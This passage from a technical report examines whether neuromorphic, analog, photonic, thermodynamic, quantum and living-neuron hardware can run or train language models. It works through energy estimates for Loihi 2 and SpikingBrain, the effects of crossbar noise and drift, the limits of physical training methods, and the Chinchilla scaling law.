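The cost of running such a chip rises with the number of spikes. *SpikeBill* (2026), a program that estimates these costs, puts the energy for one spike to act on one synapse of Intel's first Loihi chip at about 24 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Updating a neuron takes 51 picojoules per step, whether or not it fires. Suppose that 1,000 neurons each connect to 1,000 others, and that a share *r* of them fires. One step then takes

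$$E = 24r \times 10^6 + 51 \times 10^3\ \text{picojoules} \approx (24r + 0.05)\ \text{microjoules}$$

That is 0.3 microjoules if 1% of the neurons fire, 2.5 if 10% fire and 24 if all of them do. An H100 at full speed would need about 1.4 microjoules for the same million multiplications and additions, so the GPU uses less energy once more than about 6% of the neurons fire. If the network needs eight steps to pass on one value, the spikes from all eight count towards that threshold. *SpikeBill*'s estimates for Loihi 2 are 35% lower, which would raise the threshold to about 9%.

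But an H100 uses as little as 1.4 microjoules only when it serves many requests at once. With a single user, it first has to read a million weights from memory. At 8 bits each, that takes 0.3 microseconds and uses about 210 microjoules at full power, so the Loihi chip would use less energy even if every neuron fired. A neuromorphic chip therefore needs sparse activity to be more efficient than a busy data centre, but on a device with one user, keeping the weights beside the circuits that do the arithmetic might be enough.

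These calculations leave out the energy for carrying spikes between cores and chips, which also grows with activity. In *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks*, Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025) warn that the advantage of event-driven chips shrinks as firing rates rise, and that converting an ordinary network into spikes can also reduce it. The fly simulations in the last section showed the same pattern in running time rather than energy. Brains keep the advantage because their activity is sparse. According to Yousefzadeh, only 1% to 10% of their neurons are usually active at any moment.

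### Loihi 2, SpiNNaker 2 and NorthPole

Not every chip called neuromorphic uses spikes. Loihi 2 does, but its spikes can carry whole numbers as well as a yes or no, so it can also run networks that aren't strictly spiking. SpiNNaker 2, which grew out of the European Human Brain Project, is an array of small general-purpose processors with added circuits for particular tasks. Neuromorphic chips also differ a lot in efficiency. Yousefzadeh reports a test of one small network in which SpiNNaker 2 used 7.1 microjoules per answer and the first Loihi used 372.

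IBM's NorthPole has memory beside its processing units but isn't a spiking chip. Patel and Singh report that it is up to five times as energy-efficient as an H100 at image recognition. This result is evidence for putting memory closer to the arithmetic, not for using spikes. The efficiency gain may not carry over to language models, which usually have far more weights to fit into the chip's memory.

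### A language model on Loihi 2

The best evidence from physical chips comes from Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*. They adapted a language model with 370 million weights, each of which can only be −*c*, 0 or *c* for some constant *c*. Multiplying by such a weight amounts to adding, subtracting or skipping the input, apart from one rescaling at the end. The model also has no attention, the mechanism for which other language models need a key-value cache. Each layer keeps a memory *h* of fixed size and updates it with every token:

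$$h_t = f_t\,h_{t-1} + (1 - f_t)\,c_t$$

Here *c*<sub>t</sub> is new information from the current token, and *f*<sub>t</sub>, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old memory is kept. The computation per token therefore stays the same however long the text gets. The units send one another 16-bit numbers, so this isn't a spiking network in the strict sense.

The team put each of the model's 24 blocks on its own Loihi 2 chip and compared this setup with two ordinary language models running on a Jetson Orin Nano, a 15-watt Nvidia GPU for small devices. The table shows the Jetson's best figures across texts of different lengths, with energy in millijoules (mJ) per token.

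| Model and chip | Generating text | Reading a prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 370 million weights, Loihi 2 | 41.5 tokens/s, 405 mJ | 6,632 tokens/s, 3.7 mJ |
| Llama-style, 400 million, Jetson | 15.2 tokens/s, 719 mJ | 3,153 tokens/s, 6.8 mJ |
| Qwen2, 500 million, Jetson | 15.4 tokens/s, 785 mJ | 3,861 tokens/s, 4.4 mJ |

Loihi 2 generated text almost three times as fast as Qwen2 and used a little over half the energy. When reading prompts, it was 1.7 times as fast and used 16% less energy.

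It's hard to say how much of this is due to the chip. The Loihi model had a different design from the other two and used 8-bit weights where they used 16-bit ones. It also averaged about 40% on six language tests, against 51% for Qwen2. The experiment left out the layers that turn tokens into internal numbers and back, which would take seven more chips.

The comparison with a large GPU is even less informative. On an H100, the same 370-million-weight model produced only about 13 tokens a second and used 10 joules per token, roughly 25 times as much as on Loihi 2. But an H100 can read 370 million 16-bit weights in about 0.22 milliseconds, which would allow about 4,500 tokens a second. The H100 must have spent nearly all its time on overheads, probably including the launch delays that Chen measured on larger models.

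Abreu and colleagues first estimated the whole model's performance from one block on one chip. They predicted 59 millijoules per generated token, but the full model on 24 chips used almost seven times that. The estimate left out communication between chips, and the team expects to close much of the gap by optimising the system. They may be right, since *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites a later result on Loihi 2 with up to four times the throughput of edge GPUs and a tenth of the energy. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) extrapolates from the 24-chip measurements and calculates that a version of the 370-million-weight model with mostly silent units would generate text with 5.4 times less energy than the original.

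Size is a bigger obstacle. The model needs 31 chips for all its layers, or one for every 12 million weights. At that density, the 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in Intel's Hala Point system would hold about 14 billion weights, and the 100-billion-weight model from the start of the report would need about 8,400 chips. *SpikeToken* (2026), which describes a spiking method for splitting text into tokens, concludes that neuromorphic hardware isn't ready for large language models because even the biggest systems have too few synapses. That is true for the largest models, but by this estimate a model with 7 billion weights should fit.

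### Larger spiking models without spiking chips

All the larger spiking language models described here ran on conventional chips. A group led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences produced two of the best known, SpikingBrain 1.0 and 2.0.

Pan and colleagues built SpikingBrain 1.0 from Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B. They replaced most of its attention with kinds that need less computation and trained it on another 150 billion tokens, using hundreds of GPUs from the Chinese maker MetaX. This produced two models, one with 7 billion weights and one with 76 billion. The smaller one recovered nearly 90% of the original's performance.

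Then they converted the numbers that pass between layers into spikes. They divided each number by a threshold, which they set from the average size of the numbers, and rounded the result to a whole number. With a threshold of 0.5, the value 2.5 becomes 5. In binary, 5 is 101, so the unit sends a spike in the first and third of three steps. A spike in each step counts for twice as much as one in the step before. Each value needed only 1.13 spikes on average, and the conversion lowered the models' average scores by about 2%.

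Pan and colleagues estimate that this would use 97.7% less energy than ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. They multiply 1.13 spikes by 0.03 picojoules, the energy for one 8-bit addition, and compare the result with 1.5 picojoules for a 16-bit multiplication and addition. However, the addition accounts for only a small part of the energy a spike uses. *SpikeBill*'s figure for the first Loihi, which covers the whole event at the synapse, is 800 times the 0.03 picojoules for an addition. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate assumes idealised hardware. SpikingBrain 1.0 also starts answering a million-token prompt 26.5 times as fast as Qwen2.5, but it runs on H100s, and the speedup comes from its more efficient attention, not the spikes.

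*SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SpikingBrain 2.0, a 5-billion-weight model converted from Qwen3-4B. Converting it and making a second version that also handles images took under 7,000 hours of A100 time, or about nine days on 32 GPUs. On eight tests, the spiking form scored 0.69% lower than the same model at full precision and 3.6% lower than Qwen3-4B. The loss relative to Qwen3-4B was much larger on hard problems. On the AIME'24 competition problems, SpikingBrain's reasoning version scored 33% even before the conversion to spikes, while Qwen3-4B's reasoning version scored 77%. Further training raised SpikingBrain's score to 47%.

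The group did not use a neuromorphic chip either. They designed a circuit for the spiking arithmetic and simulated it with real inputs from the network. It used about 47% less power than a simulated 8-bit multiplier and took up 71% less area. But energy use also depends on how long a circuit runs, and the spiking circuit takes in each value over seven steps. If that makes it slower than the multiplier, some or all of the energy saving disappears.

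The spike-driven model of Xu, Qiu and colleagues shows the benefit of those extra steps. They converted Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 14 billion weights, again without a neuromorphic chip. About 21% of the possible spikes occurred. The table shows their results for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Version | Time steps | Estimated energy | GSM8K score |
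| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | – | 36.7 J | 48.6% |
| Spiking, 4-bit weights | 8 | 0.75 J | 18.8% |
| Spiking, 4-bit weights | 16 | 1.5 J | 31.8% |
| Spiking, 6-bit weights | 32 | 4.6 J | 46.6% |

The version that uses the least energy loses more than half of the model's score. Recovering nearly all of that loss takes six times as much energy, which by this estimate is still an eighth of what the original uses.

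When researchers have run spiking language models on real hardware, the gains have been smaller or absent. *SymbolicLight V1* (2026) reports that a spiking model with 194 million weights generated 23 tokens a second on a desktop GPU, while a version of GPT-2 of similar size generated 92 and used a third of the energy per token. Silent units save little on a GPU unless its software skips them. *SymbolicLight V2* (2026) describes an FPGA prototype that does skip them. Skipping silent units and not loading unused memory together made the model 35.5% faster and cut its estimated energy use by 27.6%.

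### Why training is harder

Standard training calculates how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. This rate of change is called the gradient, and a spike doesn't have a usable one. For example, if a neuron has a charge of 0.90 and a threshold of 1, a slightly larger weight might raise the charge to 0.91, but the neuron still wouldn't fire and the error wouldn't change. The gradient is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where the output jumps and the gradient is undefined. Training therefore can't use the fact that the neuron was close to firing.

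One workaround is the surrogate gradient. The network still uses the hard threshold when it runs, but the training program calculates corrections as if the threshold were a smooth curve. A common choice for its slope is

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial v} \approx \frac{1}{(1 + 10\,|v - \theta|)^2}$$

This gives 0.25 for a charge of 0.9 and about 0.01 for a charge of 0.2, so the neurons closest to firing change most. The method works, but the program has to calculate every time step in order and store all of them. Yousefzadeh calls training spiking networks on GPUs extremely slow.

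The other workaround is to train an ordinary network and convert it. The developer chooses thresholds so that each unit's spike count approximates the value it passed on before conversion. This avoids the gradient problem but can require many time steps, as the table above shows. SpikingBrain 1.0 combines the two ideas. While its developers adjust the model, they treat a series of spikes as one whole number and calculate the gradient as if that number hadn't been rounded.

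Both workarounds rely on GPUs, and conversion also requires a model that has already been trained. Pan and colleagues note that SpikingBrain 1.0 needed only about 2% of the data required to train a comparable model from scratch. It needed so little because it was converted from Qwen2.5, which Alibaba had already trained on 18 trillion tokens.

Training on the neuromorphic chips themselves would be limited by their small memories. Each core has 128 kilobytes for synapses, so all of Hala Point has about 18 gigabytes. Standard training of even the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 takes over a hundred times as much, mostly to store intermediate results that the gradient calculation needs later. A learning rule that used only information available at each synapse would not need most of that memory, but nobody has shown that such a rule can train a large language model.

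It's also unclear how well spiking models would do if developers trained them from scratch at a large scale. We can't tell from the converted models, because most of their ability comes from the models they were converted from. For ordinary language models, researchers have found scaling laws, which are formulas that predict the error from the amount of data and computation. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) studies such laws for spiking models.

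### Sensors, robots and learning on the job

Advocates of neuromorphic chips mostly have other uses in mind. The clearest is processing data from sensors that are always on but rarely detect anything, such as a camera that sends a signal only when something in view changes. Xu, Qiu and colleagues cite Speck, a chip that combines such a camera with a spiking processor. It draws 0.42 milliwatts when nothing happens and up to 15 milliwatts in typical vision tasks. Neuroscience News' *Neuromorphic Chip Decodes Brain's Emotion Waves* (2026) describes a spiking design that recognises emotions from brain waves in 18 microseconds, using a fortieth of the energy of a standard network. The input in these tasks is already sparse, so the chip needs no extra work to make it sparse. Xu, Banerjee and Gupta consider the energy savings most dependable in this kind of work.

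Robots are a natural next use for neuromorphic chips, because they can't benefit from batching. Wei Rong (2026), in *WRC2026*, reports that Alois Knoll of the Technical University of Munich asked in a talk whether the world could supply enough electricity for one to ten billion humanoid robots with today's way of computing. According to the article, robots are starting to use brain-inspired chips for perception and low-level control, not to replace the main model. That fits the evidence, since these are small tasks with one stream of data and long quiet periods.

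The most ambitious hope is continual learning, in which a chip keeps learning while in use. A chip that stores each weight beside the neuron that uses it could in principle adjust the weight there, so a device could learn from its owner or surroundings without sending data anywhere. SpiNNaker chips have run many learning rules of this kind. Continual learning would be a new ability, because the weights of most language models stay fixed once they are in use. But no experiment described here shows a neuromorphic chip learning continually at anything like the scale of a modern language model.

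Sceptics can reply that conventional accelerators keep adopting the same ideas. Low precision is already standard, and Mixtral activates 28% of its weights, which is not far from the 21% firing rate in the spike-driven model. Besides the spiking version of SpikingBrain 2.0, Pan and colleagues made one that uses 8-bit numbers on existing Nvidia GPUs. It lost only 0.24% in accuracy and ran up to 2.5 times as fast as the full-precision model, though less than 1.5 times as fast at most prompt lengths. That speed-up is already available to anyone with an H100, while the spiking version's power savings depend on a chip that doesn't exist yet.

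GPUs work efficiently when a model skips large blocks of weights, as Mixtral does, but inefficiently when the zeros are scattered at random, because keeping track of them takes time and memory. Loihi 2, by contrast, can skip a single inactive unit with little overhead. This advantage could become important if researchers find ways to keep most of a large model's units inactive without losing accuracy.

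So far, neuromorphic chips have made some small tasks more efficient but haven't given AI any ability it lacked on GPUs. Language models whose units have been converted to exchange spikes instead of continuous numbers do the same things as the originals, but on average they do them slightly, or sometimes much, worse. Most of a model's ability survives the conversion, which is at least modest support for substrate independence.

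## Can analog, photonic, quantum or living hardware run and train advanced AI?

In simulations of analog chips, language models with up to 16 billion weights keep most of their ability if researchers correct for the hardware's errors. The models that have run on real analog, photonic or quantum devices are far smaller, and nobody seems to have trained a large language model on any of them.

Analog computers represent numbers by continuous physical quantities, such as voltages. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) explains that this doesn't let them compute anything new. Real devices are noisy, and if an answer has to survive arbitrarily small disturbances, analog computers can compute only the Turing-computable functions. An ideal device that handled real numbers exactly could solve problems that no Turing machine can, because one number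 with endless digits can hold unlimited information. The length of the path that an analog circuit's variables trace out is a better measure of effort than running time, since an engineer can often make the same circuit run ten times faster. By that measure, analog and digital machines can solve the same problems with effort that grows no faster than a power of the problem's size. Analog hardware might instead reduce the energy and delay of calculations that GPUs can already do.

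### How a crossbar multiplies

Most analog AI chips are built around the crossbar, a grid of wires with a memory cell at every crossing. Each cell stores one weight as a conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through it. The inputs arrive as voltages on the rows. By the two circuit laws from the start of the report, the current out of column *j* is a sum over the rows *i*:

$$I_j = \sum_i G_{ij} V_i$$

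Suppose the two rows of a tiny crossbar carry 0.2 and 0.1 volts, and the conductances in microsiemens are

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 30 \\ 20 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Then the currents in microamps are

$$I_1 = 10 \times 0.2 + 20 \times 0.1 = 4.0, \qquad I_2 = 30 \times 0.2 + 5 \times 0.1 = 6.5$$

A crossbar with 512 rows and 512 columns does 262,144 multiplications at once in the same way. Conductances can't be negative, so many chips store a weight as the difference between the conductances of two cells.

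If each cell is off by 5% in a random direction, the first column might hold 10.5 and 19, and the second 28.5 and 5.25. The first column still gives 4.0, because its two errors happen to cancel. The second gives 6.225, which is 4% too low. Having more rows doesn't reduce the relative error much. Random errors partly cancel in a long sum, but so do the products, because a network has both positive and negative weights. The typical error therefore stays at about 5% of the typical output, and the next layer adds its own errors.

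### Programming error, drift and conversion

Real cells are often worse than that. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (Chowdhury et al., 2026) uses a formula that other researchers fitted to a 64-core phase-change memory chip, which stores a value by how much of a material is crystalline rather than glassy. By that formula, a weight half as large as the biggest in its column typically misses its target by 10% of its own value, and a weight one tenth as large as the biggest misses by about 30%. This programming error occurs when the chip writes the weights. Reading them adds further noise, which changes from one use to the next.

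Stored values also drift. The conductance of phase-change memory falls roughly as

$$G(t) = G_0 \left(\frac{t}{t_0}\right)^{-\nu}$$

With *ν* = 0.05, a plausible value, a cell after a day keeps 57% of the conductance it had at one second. The chip can multiply its outputs by a constant to make up for the average loss. But *ν* differs from cell to cell, so the weights still change relative to one another.

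The third difficulty is converting between digital and analog signals. Most designs keep operations such as attention digital, so every crossbar needs converters that turn digital inputs into voltages and output currents back into digital values. A model with 8 billion weights would fill about 30,500 crossbars of 512 by 512 cells and need 15.6 million output conversions per token, one for every 512 multiplications. A larger crossbar would spread each conversion over more multiplications, but it would need a more precise converter to distinguish between its longer sums. Precise converters use a lot of space and energy, so designers tend to use coarse ones that round or clip the outputs.

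Some estimates leave out the energy needed to convert between analog and digital signals. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) calculates that a crossbar chip could run a 7-billion-weight model on about 0.3 millijoules per token, "before conversion". An H100 at full speed needs about 10 millijoules for the same arithmetic. The 33-fold advantage is therefore an upper limit, and it rests on a theoretical estimate.

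Space is a constraint too, because every weight needs its own cells. *3D-NAND-CIM* (2026) describes an analog flash-memory design that fits 4.8 million weights on a square millimetre. At that density, the 100-billion-weight model from the start of the report would need about 208 square centimetres of silicon, or 26 times the area of an H100 chip. That much silicon is feasible for a data centre but not for a phone. A model with 3 billion weights would need just over 6 square centimetres.

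### Moving trained language models onto crossbars

The broadest test so far is in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026), which simulated five language models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, on phase-change memory and on resistive memory, another kind of cell that keeps its conductance without power. The simulated chips used 4-, 6- or 8-bit converters and were tested one day after programming. In most settings, the unmodified models' accuracy fell to near chance, about 25% on the four multiple-choice tests used. Microsoft's 14-billion-weight Phi-4 dropped from 74.4% to 27.0% on resistive memory with 6-bit converters.

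Karfakis and Gupta then corrected for the errors without retraining, mainly by mixing a crossbar's outputs before they reach the converters. Suppose four outputs should be 8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and the converter, which has to cover values up to 8, works in steps of 1. It rounds the three small outputs to zero. The chip can instead store a different set of weights, so that each column delivers half the result of adding three of the outputs and subtracting the fourth. The currents are then 4.2, 4.2, 4.2 and −3.4. The largest value has almost halved, so the converter can work in steps of 0.5 and reads 4, 4, 4 and −3.5. Applying the same mixing again, this time digitally, gives 7.75, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, which is not exact but no longer loses the small outputs. Similar mixing of the inputs makes the largest weights smaller, which reduces the damage from programming error and drift.

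The correction raised the language models' accuracy by 28.1 percentage points on average and increased the number of operations by less than 1%. It brought Phi-4 back up to 72.2% in the setting above. With 6-bit and 8-bit converters, Phi-4 and the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 both came within 4 points of their digital scores, while the smallest models remained further below theirs. Using 4-bit converters lowered accuracy by another 3 points on average. The larger models did better, which is encouraging, but five models are too few to establish a trend.

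IBM had earlier taken a more expensive route. Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025), in *Analog Foundation Models*, trained existing models further with simulated analog errors, so that the models learned to tolerate them. This takes billions of tokens of training. Karfakis and Gupta recreated IBM's test conditions in simulation and compared the two methods:

| Model | Unmodified | IBM's retraining | Correction without retraining |
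| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion weights) | 72.9% | 79.7% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion weights) | 36.4% | 45.5% | 42.8% |

Retraining still gives better results, but only slightly. How badly the unmodified models fail depends heavily on the converters and noise that researchers assume. Under IBM's assumptions, the table shows Phi-3-mini losing some accuracy, but far from all of it. IBM's models also tolerate low-precision digital chips. Büchel and colleagues report that these models improved more with extra computation when answering than models trained for ordinary low precision did.

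Developers may want to adapt a model to a new task after it is on the chip. IBM's *Efficient Transformer Adaptation for Analog In-Memory Computing Using Low-Rank Adapters* leaves the analog weights fixed and trains a small digital add-on. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026) simulates an analog add-on, which is harder because an analog cell can only change in steps. If weights range from −1 to 1 in 100 steps, each step is 0.02, and an update of 0.003 is too small to write. The method stores such updates digitally until they add up to a full step, which takes seven updates of that size.

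In one test, part of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 was analog, and the model answered factual questions. Its score for overlap with the correct answers was 43.6% with one common training method. The score was 28.7% without the stored updates and 24.5% without a second technique, which protects the few unusually large inputs. With perfect converters, the full method scored 47.8%.

### Keeping the sensitive parts digital

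Some parts of a model tolerate noise much better than others, so a chip could keep the sensitive parts digital. Chowdhury and colleagues tested this on mixture-of-experts models, which, like Mixtral, use only a few groups of weights, called experts, for each token. In the 7-billion-weight OLMoE, making only the attention layers analog did more damage than making only the least sensitive experts analog, even though the attention layers hold 3.9% of the model's weights and those experts hold 81.5%. Every token passes through attention, whereas an expert's errors affect only the tokens it handles.

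The next table shows their estimates for OLMoE with 32 requests at a time. The simulations use either the measured chip's noise or 2.5 times as much, and the accuracy figures exclude converter errors.

| Weights kept digital | Tokens per second | Tokens per joule | Accuracy, normal noise | Accuracy, 2.5× noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 4,220 | 10.6 | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| 28.7% | 14,514 | 36 | 62.5% | 59.6% |
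| 17.0% | 24,924 | 62 | 62.4% | 58.6% |
| 5.4% | 49,781 | 124 | 62.0% | 56.7% |
| 0% | 768 | 23,949 | 61.1% | 49.7% |

The all-analog version uses about 2,270 times less energy than the digital one. Moving 5.4% of the weights back to digital hardware cuts that advantage to a factor of 12, because those weights then account for nearly all the energy used. Claims that analog chips will cut energy use a thousandfold usually depend on leaving almost nothing digital. The all-analog version is also the slowest in the table, because batching doesn't speed it up.

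The key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for each conversation, is especially hard to keep in analog memory because the chip has to write new entries with every token. *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulated an analog cache for nine models, with noise fitted to measurements from hundreds of chips. The noise raised average perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, from 11.06 to 33.91. Most of the damage came from noise in the entries for the first few tokens of a text, which models attend to heavily regardless of content, and for the most recent tokens. Keeping the entries for the first 8 and latest 120 tokens in digital memory lowered perplexity to 11.95.

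All these results come from simulations. The simulations use noise models based partly on measurements of real cells, but they can still miss faults that appear only when thousands of crossbars work together. In 2025 a team at IBM ran the language model ALBERT on a physical analog chip. ALBERT reuses one set of about 7 million weights in all of its layers, while the simulated Phi-4 has roughly 2,000 times as many weights.

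### Training on a physical system

Training is harder than inference to move off digital hardware. Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate the gradient, works backwards through the layers and needs an exact description of what each one did. Nobody has that description for a noisy physical device. *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) reviews the alternatives.

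Physics-aware training combines the device with a digital model of it. The device processes the input, then a computer compares the output with the right answer and uses the digital model to calculate how to change the device's settings. The model can be inaccurate, because the corrections only have to point in roughly the right direction. Researchers have trained optical, mechanical and electronic systems this way, including an optical one with 10,000 adjustable parameters. But someone has to build the digital model and run it throughout training, and both become difficult as the device grows.

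Perturbation methods need no model. They change all the weights slightly at random and measure how the error changes. Suppose the error would rise by 0.4 per unit of the first weight and by 0.1 per unit of the second, but the trainer doesn't know this. Raising the first weight by 0.01 and lowering the second by 0.01 raises the error by 0.003. Dividing 0.003 by each weight's change gives estimates of 0.3 and −0.3. Raising both weights by 0.01 raises the error by 0.005, which gives estimates of 0.5 and 0.5. Averaging the two trials gives 0.4 and 0.1, the true values.

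The number of trials needed for a good estimate grows in proportion to the number of weights, so most researchers assumed the method would be hopeless for large networks. Oripov, Dienstfrey and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling of hardware-compatible perturbative training algorithms*, found that training doesn't need a good estimate at every step. In their numerical experiments, the time to reach a given accuracy often fell as networks got larger, and the method matched backpropagation on networks of up to about a million weights. It is unclear whether this pattern continues up to an 8-billion-weight language model, which is about 8,000 times larger.

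Local learning trains each layer on its own measure of success, so no error signal has to travel back through the device. One version sends correct and incorrect examples through the system and trains each layer to respond differently to them. It has worked with sound waves, microwaves and light, but only in small laboratory demonstrations. Equilibrium propagation, another family of methods, uses systems that naturally settle into a low-energy state. The system settles once freely and once with its output nudged towards the right answer, and the difference between the two states shows how to change each weight. A version run on a D-Wave quantum annealer learned to recognise handwritten digits as well as software did.

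Momeni and colleagues concluded in 2024 that none of these methods had matched backpropagation at the scale of modern AI, and the later million-weight result doesn't change that. A network trained on one imperfect device may fail on another. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton calls this mortal computation.

### A chip "up to 478 times faster"

In July 2026, *Science* published *A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* (2026), by researchers in Beijing and Shanghai. Chik (2026) reported it under the headline *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'*. The chip is cleverly engineered, but the headline could easily mislead readers into thinking that the chip runs AI models 478 times as fast as a GPU.

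The chip reconstructed the folded surface of a person's brain as a three-dimensional mesh; it did not run a language model. A small neural network describes how a simple closed surface should deform, and the system follows that deformation in many short steps. The designers used the drift of the memory cells, normally a nuisance, to set the length of each step, which replaces a search that a digital chip would have to carry out.

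The GPU was an A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. The task suits GPUs poorly because it is a long series of small steps, which leaves little chance to do many calculations at once. The speed-up was 3.8 to 36 times over other chips designed for this kind of calculation. The speed-up over the A100 was 50 to 478 times, but that comparison relied partly on simulations. It also holds only for the accuracy and mesh size that the team chose, as Zheng and Valov (2026) note in *利用物理特性实现存内计算*, a commentary on the paper.

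Zheng and Valov add that moving weights between memory and processor causes only about a quarter of the delay on conventional machines. If a chip makes a share *f* of a job *s* times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

With *f* = 0.25, even an infinitely fast transfer of weights would make the job only 1.33 times as fast. Most of the gain must come from other sources, such as the drift trick and circuits that do only this calculation. The result would not carry over to a broader workload. By the same formula, if such calculations took up a tenth of a program's running time, speeding them up 478-fold would make the whole program only 1.11 times as fast.

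Peking University's announcement, *PKU-led research team develops world's first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026), claims more than the newspapers did. The chip takes 2.12 milliseconds per step, comparable to the timing of signals in the brain. But its computing arrays cover just 0.28 square millimetres, and similar timing doesn't show that the chip can do as much as the brain.

### Photonic processors

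Photonic processors multiply by changing the strength of a beam of light and add by combining beams at a detector. Light can carry many signals through the same component at once and passes through it almost instantly.

One of the most capable photonic processors was described by the company Lightmatter in *Nature* in April 2025. It ran small networks, including versions of the image classifier ResNet and the early language model BERT, with accuracy close to that of digital chips. It performed 65.5 trillion operations a second on about 80 watts, or 0.8 trillion per joule. The H100, a GPU that was already three years old, performs 1.4 trillion per joule, so the photonic processor was less efficient, although a first prototype can probably be improved.

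The main obstacle to running large models on photonic chips is that optical components are much bigger than transistors. Lightmatter's four 128-by-128 grids hold only 65,536 weights at a time. Running a model with 100 billion weights would mean refilling the grids about 1.5 million times for every token. The weights come from electronic memory, so the memory bottleneck remains, and the chip also has to convert between optical and electronic signals. Light may prove more useful for carrying data between ordinary chips than for computing.

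### Thermodynamic chips

Programs that generate text or images have to make random choices, and digital chips use arithmetic to imitate randomness. A thermodynamic chip gets it from the natural fluctuations of its own circuits. Designers set the connections between its elements so that a state with energy *E* occurs with a probability proportional to

$$e^{-E/T}$$

where *T* sets the strength of the fluctuations. Reading the elements at some moment then gives a random sample from the distribution that the designers wanted.

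This hardware is at an early stage. In 2025 the American startup Normal Computing published results from a circuit board with eight connected elements, which drew random samples and inverted small matrices. Extropic, whose language-model-like networks appeared at the start of the report, calculated in October 2025 that a chip it had proposed could generate simple pictures of clothing with about one ten-thousandth of the energy a GPU needs. Existing language models consist mostly of ordinary multiplications, which random fluctuations don't help with. Developers would have to invent and train another kind of model, and nobody has shown that such models can compete at a large scale.

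### Quantum computers

Quantum computers are the most likely exception to the rule that new hardware only makes the same calculations modestly more efficient. They cannot compute anything that a Turing machine can't. But Ulmann and colleagues note that for some problems, such as factoring large numbers, the number of steps appears to grow far more slowly with problem size on a quantum computer than on any conventional one.

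In October 2025, Google reported that its Willow quantum chip had used 65 qubits to simulate how a disturbance spreads through a quantum system. The calculation took about two hours, and Google estimated that one of the fastest supercomputers would need about three years. The task was a quantum physics problem, which suits a quantum computer unusually well.

Nobody knows of a comparable speed-up for running a language model, and loading the weights is a large part of the problem. In principle, 37 qubits could hold 100 billion weights, because their joint state has 2³⁷, or about 137 billion, components. But copying the weights into that state from ordinary memory takes on the order of 100 billion operations, or about 28 hours at an optimistic million reliable operations a second. Measuring the qubits then yields only 37 bits and destroys the state, so the machine would have to load everything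 again. A special quantum memory could speed up the loading, but it would need about as many physical components as there are weights. Today's machines also make too many errors for long calculations, and correcting those errors takes many physical qubits for each reliable one.

### Living neurons

Cultured neurons are the only hardware here that learns without anyone designing a training method for it, at least at first. Scientists grow the cells on electrodes that stimulate them and record their activity. In 2022 the Australian company Cortical Labs reported that about 800,000 human or mouse neurons improved at the video game Pong within minutes. The cells received predictable signals when they hit the ball and random ones when they missed.

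In 2025 the company began selling the CL1, a box that keeps human neurons alive for up to six months. In early 2026 an independent developer used about 200,000 neurons to play the shooting game *Doom*. They did better than random play but much worse than a good human player. Software has to translate the game into electrical pulses and the cells' responses into moves. If that software also learns, it can be hard to tell how much of any improvement came from the cells.

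A human brain has about 400,000 times as many neurons as the *Doom* culture, and it has a blood supply and an elaborate structure that a thin layer of cells lacks. The electrodes are another bottleneck, because they reach only a small fraction of the connections between cells. Nobody can set those connections to chosen values, so nobody can transfer a trained language model onto living neurons, and the cells would have to learn language within their own lifespan.

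## How does hardware shape what AI can do in practice?

Ordinary accelerators have added a great deal to what AI can do, because cheaper calculation lets developers train larger models and lets those models reason for longer. The unusual chips described in the last two sections have so far added little. Hardware also determines how quickly a machine completes work whose steps depend on one another, and it influences which methods researchers try.

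### What ten times the compute buys

A language model's error falls in a fairly predictable way as its training grows. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted the formula

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens in the training text. *L* is the loss, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The 1.69 stands for the part of the error that no amount of training removes, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

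Training takes about 6*ND* operations. With ten times the compute, a developer does best to increase both *N* and *D* by about √10, or 3.2 times. For DeepMind's own Chinchilla model, which had 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the loss would change from

$$1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94 \qquad\text{to}\qquad 1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118 \approx 1.86$$

With ten times the compute, the avoidable part of the loss shrinks by 29%, and the probability that the model typically gives to the right token rises from 14.4% to 15.5%. Epoch AI later found mistakes in the fit, and its corrected numbers give a reduction of about a third. Small gains in prediction like this can go with large gains on difficult tasks, but the formula doesn't show which tasks those will be. The 29% reduction also depends on the developer finding 3.2 times as much text. If the text can't grow and all the extra compute goes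 into a larger model, the avoidable loss shrinks by only 18%.

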